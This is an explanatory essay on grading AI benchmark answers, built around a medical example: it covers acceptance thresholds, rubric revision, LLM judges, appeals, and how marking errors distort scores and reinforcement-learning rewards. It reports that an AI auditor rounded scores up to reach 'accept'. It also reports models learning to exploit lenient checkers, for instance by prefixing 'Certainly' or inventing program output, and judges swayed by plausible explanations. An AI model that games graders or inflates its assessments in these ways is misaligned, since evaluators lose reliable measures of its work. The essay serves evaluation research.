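Even after all this, the grader may not be certain that the answer is sound. How sure she needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the answer is sound, C1 the cost of crediting an unsound answer, and C2 the cost of rejecting a sound one. Crediting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Crediting is the cheaper choice when

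p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If crediting an unsound answer is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the threshold is 1/2, and the grader should credit any answer that is more likely sound than not. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/10.

Suppose that after the first five steps the grader puts the chance that "no medication yet" is sound at 70%. That is enough to accept the answer if the two possible errors are equally bad (a 50% threshold), but not if accepting an unsound answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one (a 90% threshold). Suppose also that experts like the European cardiologist approve 95% of sound answers and 20% of unsound ones. If she approves, the odds rise from 7 to 3 to about 11 to 1, or 92%, which passes both thresholds. If she objects, the probability falls to 13%, which fails both. Consulting her is worthwhile because either reply settles the mark.

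These figures are guesses, but the grader only has to know which side of the threshold the answer is on. The benchmark's makers should decide how to weigh the two possible errors for each type of question before anyone sees the answers, so that nobody can adjust the weights to favour a particular system. Equal weights seem reasonable for the man at 135/85, because a delay would do him little harm, but nine to one may be too low for the dose of a dangerous drug.

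A high threshold for accepting disputed answers protects against accepting dangerous ones but distorts the totals. If 100 answers each have an 80% chance of being sound, a 90% threshold rejects them all, including about 80 sound ones. The test's makers should report such answers as unresolved and not count them as the AI's mistakes.

### Choosing the mark and changing the key

| Decision | When to use it | Example |
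|---|---|---|
| Full credit | The answer passes the threshold and meets everything the task asked for | "No medication yet", marked right or wrong |
| Partial credit | The choice is sound but the answer leaves out something the rubric rewards | The same answer on the nine-point rubric |
| No credit | The answer breaks a fixed constraint, or falls short of the threshold | Leaving the man at 165/105 untreated |
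| Withdraw the question | No available answer is sound, or a missing fact decides which one is | One reading of 135/85, with no option to measure again |

On the nine-point rubric, our answer scores eight because of the missing reading, or seven if it also loses a point for not telling the man that his risk is somewhat raised. Partial credit suits gaps like these, but it is a poor way to express doubt about a single answer, because half marks will be wrong whether or not the answer is sound.

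If an LLM judge helps with this step, it should only list the faults, and a fixed rule should convert them into a mark. An AI auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) correctly flagged one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 audits, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to reach "accept".

The makers then amend the key, which might now read "start medication, or wait and check again, with a reason that weighs the drug's benefit against its burden". They have to re-mark every AI's answer to the question, not just the disputed one. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that human graders revise their rubrics when unexpected answers appear, while simple LLM graders often mark each answer with no memory of earlier decisions. Unless someone adds the new wording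 to the judge's instructions, the next AI that advises waiting will lose the mark again.

The makers could instead add "under the 2025 US guideline" to the question. Every system would then have to answer it again, because the old answers were to a different question.

### Must the answer explain its departure?

An American doctor who reads "no medication yet" may wonder whether the AI's answer accounts for American guidelines, which would recommend starting a drug. Mentioning that recommendation in the answer would reassure the doctor and help the patient, who may hear different advice at his next appointment.

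But it would be unfair to require that sentence only from answers that differ from the key. An AI that writes "start medication" without mentioning the European view would then get full marks, even though the question doesn't say which continent the man lives in. When the task doesn't establish a usual practice, a rubric can offer a point for mentioning the other view, whichever treatment the answer recommends.

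When the task establishes a standard, an AI that departs from it should say so and explain why. ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark, already expects reasons from an AI that departs from its preferred order of guidelines. An answer without them should normally lose some points, and could fail if the omission would mislead the reader into doing something harmful. For example, an AI that told a Nairobi clinic to start tuberculosis drugs, without mentioning that such clinics refer these patients elsewhere, could leave a patient waiting for treatment that the clinic doesn't provide.

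The AI may also make a sound choice for a poor reason, such as advising this man to wait because blood pressure drugs don't work below 140/90. On a multiple-choice question, a person who guesses correctly gets the mark, so the AI should too. For a written answer with a rubric, the grader can credit the recommendation and withhold the points for reasoning.

If a written answer can only be marked right or wrong, the grader can change one fact to test how much the bad reason matters. Suppose the man's ten-year risk were 14%. The European guideline would recommend a drug, but an AI that believes drugs don't work in this range would still tell him to wait. Its advice was right for the first patient by luck, so the grader shouldn't credit it as evidence of clinical judgement. The same applies to an AI that reaches the keyed answer for a false reason, although graders are much less likely to check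 its reasoning.

### Can an AI talk a grader into accepting errors?

The main objection to this procedure is that a grader who listens to reasons can be persuaded by bad ones. Checking only for "start medication" is unfair to the European answer, but it keeps the mark from depending on how persuasively an answer is argued.

A plausible explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no answer key. Some of the images were medical. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation, but only 29.7% when a plausible explanation was added. Arguments written to be persuasive had no more effect than ordinary explanations, so an AI can mislead a judge without trying to.

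The explanations also made the judges less likely to reject correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%). On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. But when most of the answers under review are wrong, accepting more of them causes more errors than it prevents. If 80 of 100 disputed answers are wrong, at these rates explanations would lead the judges to accept about two more correct answers and about ten more wrong ones.

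Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so choosing the judge carefully can help. Telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. But the effect of telling them to be conservative ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of one point for another.

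Persuasive wording can mislead a judge even in mathematics, where solutions are easier to check. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judges tested gave wrong solutions higher scores when they were worded persuasively. GPT-4o was affected least, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%.

These results are a good reason not to let a judge credit an answer merely because its argument sounds convincing. They are a weaker objection to the full procedure, which checks the argument against facts and sources that the AI didn't supply. However well the AI writes, it can't change the European guideline. The grader can also check the facts before reading the AI's reasons, and the makers can use matched pairs of sound and unsound answers to measure how often their graders are fooled. Some errors will still get through, particularly when the experts share the AI's mistake, but a rigid grader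 also makes errors whenever the key is wrong or incomplete.

### Hearing an appeal

Appeals can help people find answers that the first grader marked too strictly. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a programming course in Turkey where language models graded about 850 exam papers and then reviewed 185 student appeals. The grade changed in 137 cases (74%), and the average for all the appealed work rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100.

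Some of the first marks were probably too harsh, since students complained of getting zero for partly correct work. But Aytutuldu and colleagues report no independent check of the new marks, so the second review may have been too generous. The reviewing model saw both its first evaluation and the student's objection, and either could have influenced it. Students who gave the same kind of answer but didn't appeal presumably kept their low marks, which is another reason to re-mark everyone.

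The form of an appeal can change its result. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. The models gave up a correct answer 76% of the time when a user simply replied that the answer should be a different option, but about 31% of the time when they saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. The side-by-side comparison also produced the best balance of errors corrected over errors introduced. However, these are older models, and the format doesn't remove the problem, since *Can You Trick the Grader?* found that persuasive wording still works in side-by-side comparisons.

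An appeal about our patient should therefore go to a new judge, who compares the two recommendations without knowing which one is under appeal. Whoever appeals should give reasons but not suggest a mark. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested AI adjudicators in wargames and found that how closely they followed a player's own estimate of the odds depended more on the adjudication method than on which AI judged.

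Changing a mark also doesn't always mean the marker gave in. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 93 replies that an earlier test had flagged as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. A new judge cleared 56 of them, including one where the AI had changed a wrong answer to a correct one. To find out whether an appeals process works, experts would need to re-mark a sample of successful and failed appeals without knowing which were which.

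### Which answers to review first

Reviewing disputed answers takes expert time. Suppose an AI's answer differs from the answer key on 200 of 1,000 questions, and two experts review each of those answers. If they work as fast as the lawyers who used rubrics in JudgmentBench, at 4.7 minutes per judgement, the review takes about 31 hours. If each judgement takes an hour or more, as each comparison did in GDPval, the review takes at least 400 hours. Grouping similar answers reduces this time. If ten AI systems all advise waiting and give the same reason, one decision covers all ten.

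The makers can rank the rest by the expected harm of leaving the mark unchanged. Suppose a grader has credited an answer that she thinks is 70% likely to be sound, on a question where either mistake would do one unit of harm. The expected harm is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. She has also credited an answer about a drug dose that she thinks is 95% likely to be sound, but an error there would do nine units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. An expert should review the answer about the dose first, even though the grader is surer of it.

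Marks near a pass mark or grade boundary also deserve early review. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's total marks for handwritten university exams correlated at 0.97 with a human's, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average and did so again a week later. That difference is unimportant for most students but can change the grade of someone near a boundary, so the paper recommends against replacing the human grader with the AI for those students.

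Disagreement between LLM judges is another inexpensive signal. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three models to judge each case independently and adds a fourth, GPT-6 Astra, only if they disagree on any label. For a dispute between professional traditions, the fourth judge should be a human expert. Experts should also spend some of their time reviewing a random sample of answers on which the judges agreed.

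## What marking errors do to AI scores and training

Even after experts have reviewed the most doubtful answers, some wrong marks will remain. How much they change a model's score depends on its strict error rate, the share of its sound answers that graders mark wrong, and its lenient error rate, the share of its unsound answers that they mark right:

observed score = true score × (1 − strict error rate) + (1 − true score) × lenient error rate

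Suppose a model gives sound answers to 80% of questions, and graders reject 10% of its sound answers and accept 20% of its unsound ones. It then scores 76%, with 72 points from sound answers and 4 from unsound ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same relationship to LLM judges and credits the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

### How the better model can come second

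Now suppose there are no lenient errors, but graders reject more of one model's sound answers than of another's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 90% | 85% |
| Strict error rate | 12% | 2% |
| Observed score | 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2% | 0.85 × 0.98 = 83.3% |

Model A is five points better than Model B but scores four points lower. If B's marks stay the same, A scores lower than B once graders reject more than about 7.4% of A's sound answers.

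The order changes only because the error rates differ. If graders rejected 12% of both models' sound answers, the scores would be 79.2% and 74.8%, and A would still lead. When the rates are the same for both models, marking errors multiply the gap between them by 1 − strict error rate − lenient error rate. This shrinks the gap but reverses it only if the two rates add up to more than 1.

A model trained in a different tradition from the answer key's can easily have a higher strict error rate. Suppose a fifth of the questions resemble the one about the patient at 135/85, where an American and a European answer are both sound, and the key accepts only the American one. Model B, trained mostly on American texts, gives the European answer to 10% of these questions. Model A, trained mostly on European texts, gives it to 60%. If each model's sound answers are spread evenly over the benchmark, graders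 reject 2% of B's sound answers and 12% of A's, as in the table. With a European key, the same answers would score 82.8% for A and 69.7% for B.

Those percentages are invented, but models seem to know some traditions better than others. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-5 identified guidelines from most regions more reliably than DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, but not those from mainland China, where the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen are based. This comparison tested whether a model could name the right document, so it doesn't show which treatment the model would recommend.

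Marking correct answers wrong can also affect stronger models more. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that check mathematical answers with fixed rules. The programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and a larger share when a stronger model had written them. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often harder for a program to recognise.

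Evidence is mixed on how much marking errors affect rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark in which AI systems turn questions into database queries. After the correction, the 16 systems moved five places on average, and some moved as many as nine. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items in BIRD's development set are faulty, and concludes that the ranking can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20. But in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of 103 image-recognition models, correcting the labels changed accuracy more than rank. In one part of the benchmark, the top ten models moved two places at most.

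### A false ceiling

With a strict error rate of 12% and no lenient errors, a perfect model scores 88%. Readers may think the model can still gain 12 points. They might have made the same kind of mistake with FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified before the audits.

Marking errors also make improvements below the ceiling look smaller than they are. Suppose a new model raises the true score from 95% to 99%, removing four-fifths of the mistakes. The observed score rises only from 83.6% to 87.1%, so apparent mistakes fall by about a fifth. A hospital might reasonably decide such a small improvement isn't worth the cost of switching.

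Accepting more answers doesn't necessarily give the true score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the researchers accepted additional correct labels but kept the old ones. Some of the old labels were wrong, and the model had been getting marks for matching them. When the researchers stopped accepting those wrong labels, the model lost 13% of its original successes.

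Researchers can estimate the true score by rearranging the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true score = (observed score − lenient error rate) / (1 − strict error rate − lenient error rate)

For model A, this gives 0.792 / 0.88 = 90%. To find the two error rates, experts have to mark a sample of each model's answers. If researchers applied an average strict error rate of 7% to both models, they would estimate 85.2% for A and 89.6% for B, and still rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing error rates assumes they are the same for every model. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero.

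### How a mark becomes a reward

Developers also use marks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a grader gives each answer a mark, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers with high marks more likely.

A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the question about our patient eight times. Five answers say "start medication" and three say "no medication yet". The key accepts only the first, so those five earn 1, the other three earn 0, and the average is 0.625. Training makes "start medication" more likely because those answers are 0.375 above the average, and makes "no medication yet" less likely because those are 0.625 below it. If the key accepted both, all eight would earn 1 and training would favor neither.

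The model also learns nothing from a group when the grader rejects all eight answers, even if some of them were sound.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a rule-based checker often rejected correct answers in mathematics. The researchers had a model answer a large set of problems and collected 226,000 answers that the checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of those and confirmed all but one. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the key only in language, format or notation.

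The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The strict error rate was probably much lower, because the checker presumably accepted most of the model's correct answers.

Early in a training run, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the questions, when the true figure was about 35%. Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. Using TinyV during training raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. The largest gain, ten points, was on a test whose answers are hard to check.

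### Delay, plateau or collapse

Strict errors usually do less damage in training than lenient errors that a model can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with planted errors. The table shows some of the final accuracies, taken from *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies. With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%.

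| Planted error | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Strict | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Strict | Much slower learning, then recovery |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Lenient | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Lenient | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
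| Accepts anything containing "python" | Lenient | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

The two words had different effects because the model learned to put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct reasoning, while with "python" it learned to write something that looked like a program and make up the output.

A checker with a lower error rate did not always produce better models. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. They probably learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

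Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the most important factor is whether a model can discover an error and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, scaling its speed by 1 − strict error rate − lenient error rate, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two scores. In one study they review, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors, but another model in that study collapsed when 30% were flipped.

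LLM judges make exploitable errors more often than fixed rules do. One model was trained against a judge that tended to approve answers opening with phrases like "Thought Process:", and it ended up opening 94% of its outputs that way. Replacing a rigid checker with a tolerant judge can therefore lead to fewer correct answers being rejected but more wrong ones being accepted, which is more harmful.

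Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. It is unclear how far the results apply to other models or to professional work.

### Correcting a clinical key

The closest clinical evidence comes from *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025). They studied MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as stroke risk. For the original answer key, GPT-4 extracted the facts and programs calculated the scores from them.

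Ye and colleagues had a newer AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, work out each answer five times without seeing the key, and kept a new answer when at least four attempts agreed. This process settled 887 test answers, and the original key appeared to be wrong on about a third of them. Three physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their results matched the new key on 37 and the old key on 10.

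The researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, twice on the same 4,593 questions, changing only which answers earned a reward. It scored 62.6% on the test after training with the original key and 71.4% with the corrected one, a difference of 8.7 points before rounding. This difference was much smaller than the share of faulty answers, so the model evidently still learned something useful from the original key.

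This is good evidence that a faulty key can damage training, but the size of the effect is less certain. The same AI process produced the new training answers and the new test answers, so the second model may have scored higher partly because it learned patterns in that process's answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely like for like.

Many of the old key's faults were plain mistakes, such as counting one part of a coma score twice. Others involved defensible alternatives, as in converting a dose of methadone, an opioid, into the equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12, while the current national guideline multiplies by 4.7 and warns that the result is unreliable at high doses. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Some state guidance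 still reflects the older rule, so the right answer depends on the date and the state, and the question gives neither.

### Would a professional key narrow a model to one tradition?

None of these studies trained a model on an answer key from one professional tradition and measured whether it stopped giving answers from others. But an experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests how that could happen. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Its accuracy recovered, but the score didn't show that it had stopped using English. A model whose European answers are always marked wrong could likewise recover its score by giving American ones.

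*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that training can make a model's correct answers less varied even when every correct answer earns a reward. The study used tasks with many correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A program checked each solution and recorded which correct solution it was. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a model's correct answers were less varied after reinforcement learning than before. On programming tasks, the number of problems a model solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

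The reward partly explains this. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once a model gives only correct answers, the training objective is the same whether it uses one of them or all of them. A solution that is slightly more common at the start appears in more groups, is rewarded more often and becomes even more common. Others eventually become so rare that they rarely appear in training.

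Leading models already show little variety on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts at 128 colouring problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different solutions on average. Asking again is therefore a poor way to find out whether the model can produce a different solution. This narrowing can be avoided, though. When d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each correct solution and trained on all of them equally, both variety and accuracy improved.

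The closest medical result concerns diagnosis. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to give a single diagnosis and another to give three. In 30 answers about the same patient, the single-answer version produced about four different diagnoses. The three-answer version produced about eight, and more of them were correct. But its first choice was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer version's diagnosis.

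These results make it plausible that training narrows a model to one tradition. If variety shrinks when graders reward every correct answer, it should usually shrink faster when they penalise a correct answer. But a list of possible diagnoses isn't the same as a set of professional traditions. Developers could also train on several keys and name the jurisdiction in each question, which might teach a model to follow American practice in Ohio and European practice in Paris. If the questions didn't name the jurisdiction, the model would have a reason to give whichever answer the keys accept most often.

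A narrowed model might still follow another tradition if someone supplies the guideline. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of current Australian clinical rules, found that most errors disappeared when the models were given the relevant rule. But *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* notes that a model may keep to what it learned in training even when the text it is given says otherwise.

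### Errors in safety decisions

Whether strict or lenient errors are more dangerous depends on what the score is for. In a test of dangerous capabilities, strict errors can make a model seem less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test of skills that could help someone build a weapon. Model A's true score is 90%, but strict errors lower its measured score to 79.2%, so the developer releases it without the safeguards.

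In a test of safe behaviour, accepting an unsound answer is more dangerous than rejecting a sound one. *AusClinBench* proposes that regulators let a clinical product use any model that meets a set standard on local rules. Suppose the standard is 95%. A model that is right 90% of the time would meet it if graders accepted all of its sound answers and half of its unsound ones. As in the Nairobi clinics, the local rules are the right standard here, so graders should not accept answers that follow another country's rules. Graders would also have to watch for invented rules. On five immunisation questions where the guideline gives no directive, 82% of the models' answers stated one anyway.

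A very low failure rate may mean only that the judge misses failures. If a judge catches one failure in five and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 1% implies a true rate of about 5%. This correction doesn't work for a reported rate of zero, because five times zero is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that when a judge reports no failures, only independent data, such as human checks, can put a limit on the true rate.

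Training on rubrics may do little to reduce harmful errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed rubrics for 500 tasks and found that 90.2% of the weight depended on including something in the answer, and only 8.6% on avoiding errors or other faults. After training, answers met more of the criteria about what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those about what to avoid (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

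### What a score report should disclose

A reader can't tell from "79.2%" whether a model lacks skill or follows another tradition. A useful report would give the key's jurisdiction and date, how often experts agreed when they marked independently, how many answers were in dispute, and the scores under both strict and tolerant marking. For the two invented models, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, it might look like this:

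| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 2025 US guideline | 2025 US guideline |
| Agreement between two experts on a shared sample | 88% | 88% |
| Score under strict marking (the key alone) | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Disputed answers that experts accepted | 108 | 17 |
| Score under tolerant marking | 90.0% | 85.0% |

A hospital in Ohio might still prefer B, because B is more likely to follow American practice when the prompt doesn't state the jurisdiction. It should first retest A with the jurisdiction stated in each question, since A may follow American rules correctly when the question says they apply.

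The report should also say how many disputed answers remain unresolved and whether they count as right or wrong. Experts should review every model's answers under the same rules. Otherwise, a developer could have its own model's failures re-marked and compare the higher score with a rival's original one.

The strict and tolerant scores both count an unsound answer as correct if it matches a faulty key, so experts should mark a random sample of all the answers, not only the disputed ones. A sample with 100 sound answers from each model would usually be enough to distinguish a strict error rate of 12% from one of 2%, though it wouldn't measure either precisely.

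When developers use a key for training, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's strict and lenient error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. A grader that made few mistakes on the early answers may make many more once the model has learned what the grader accepts.
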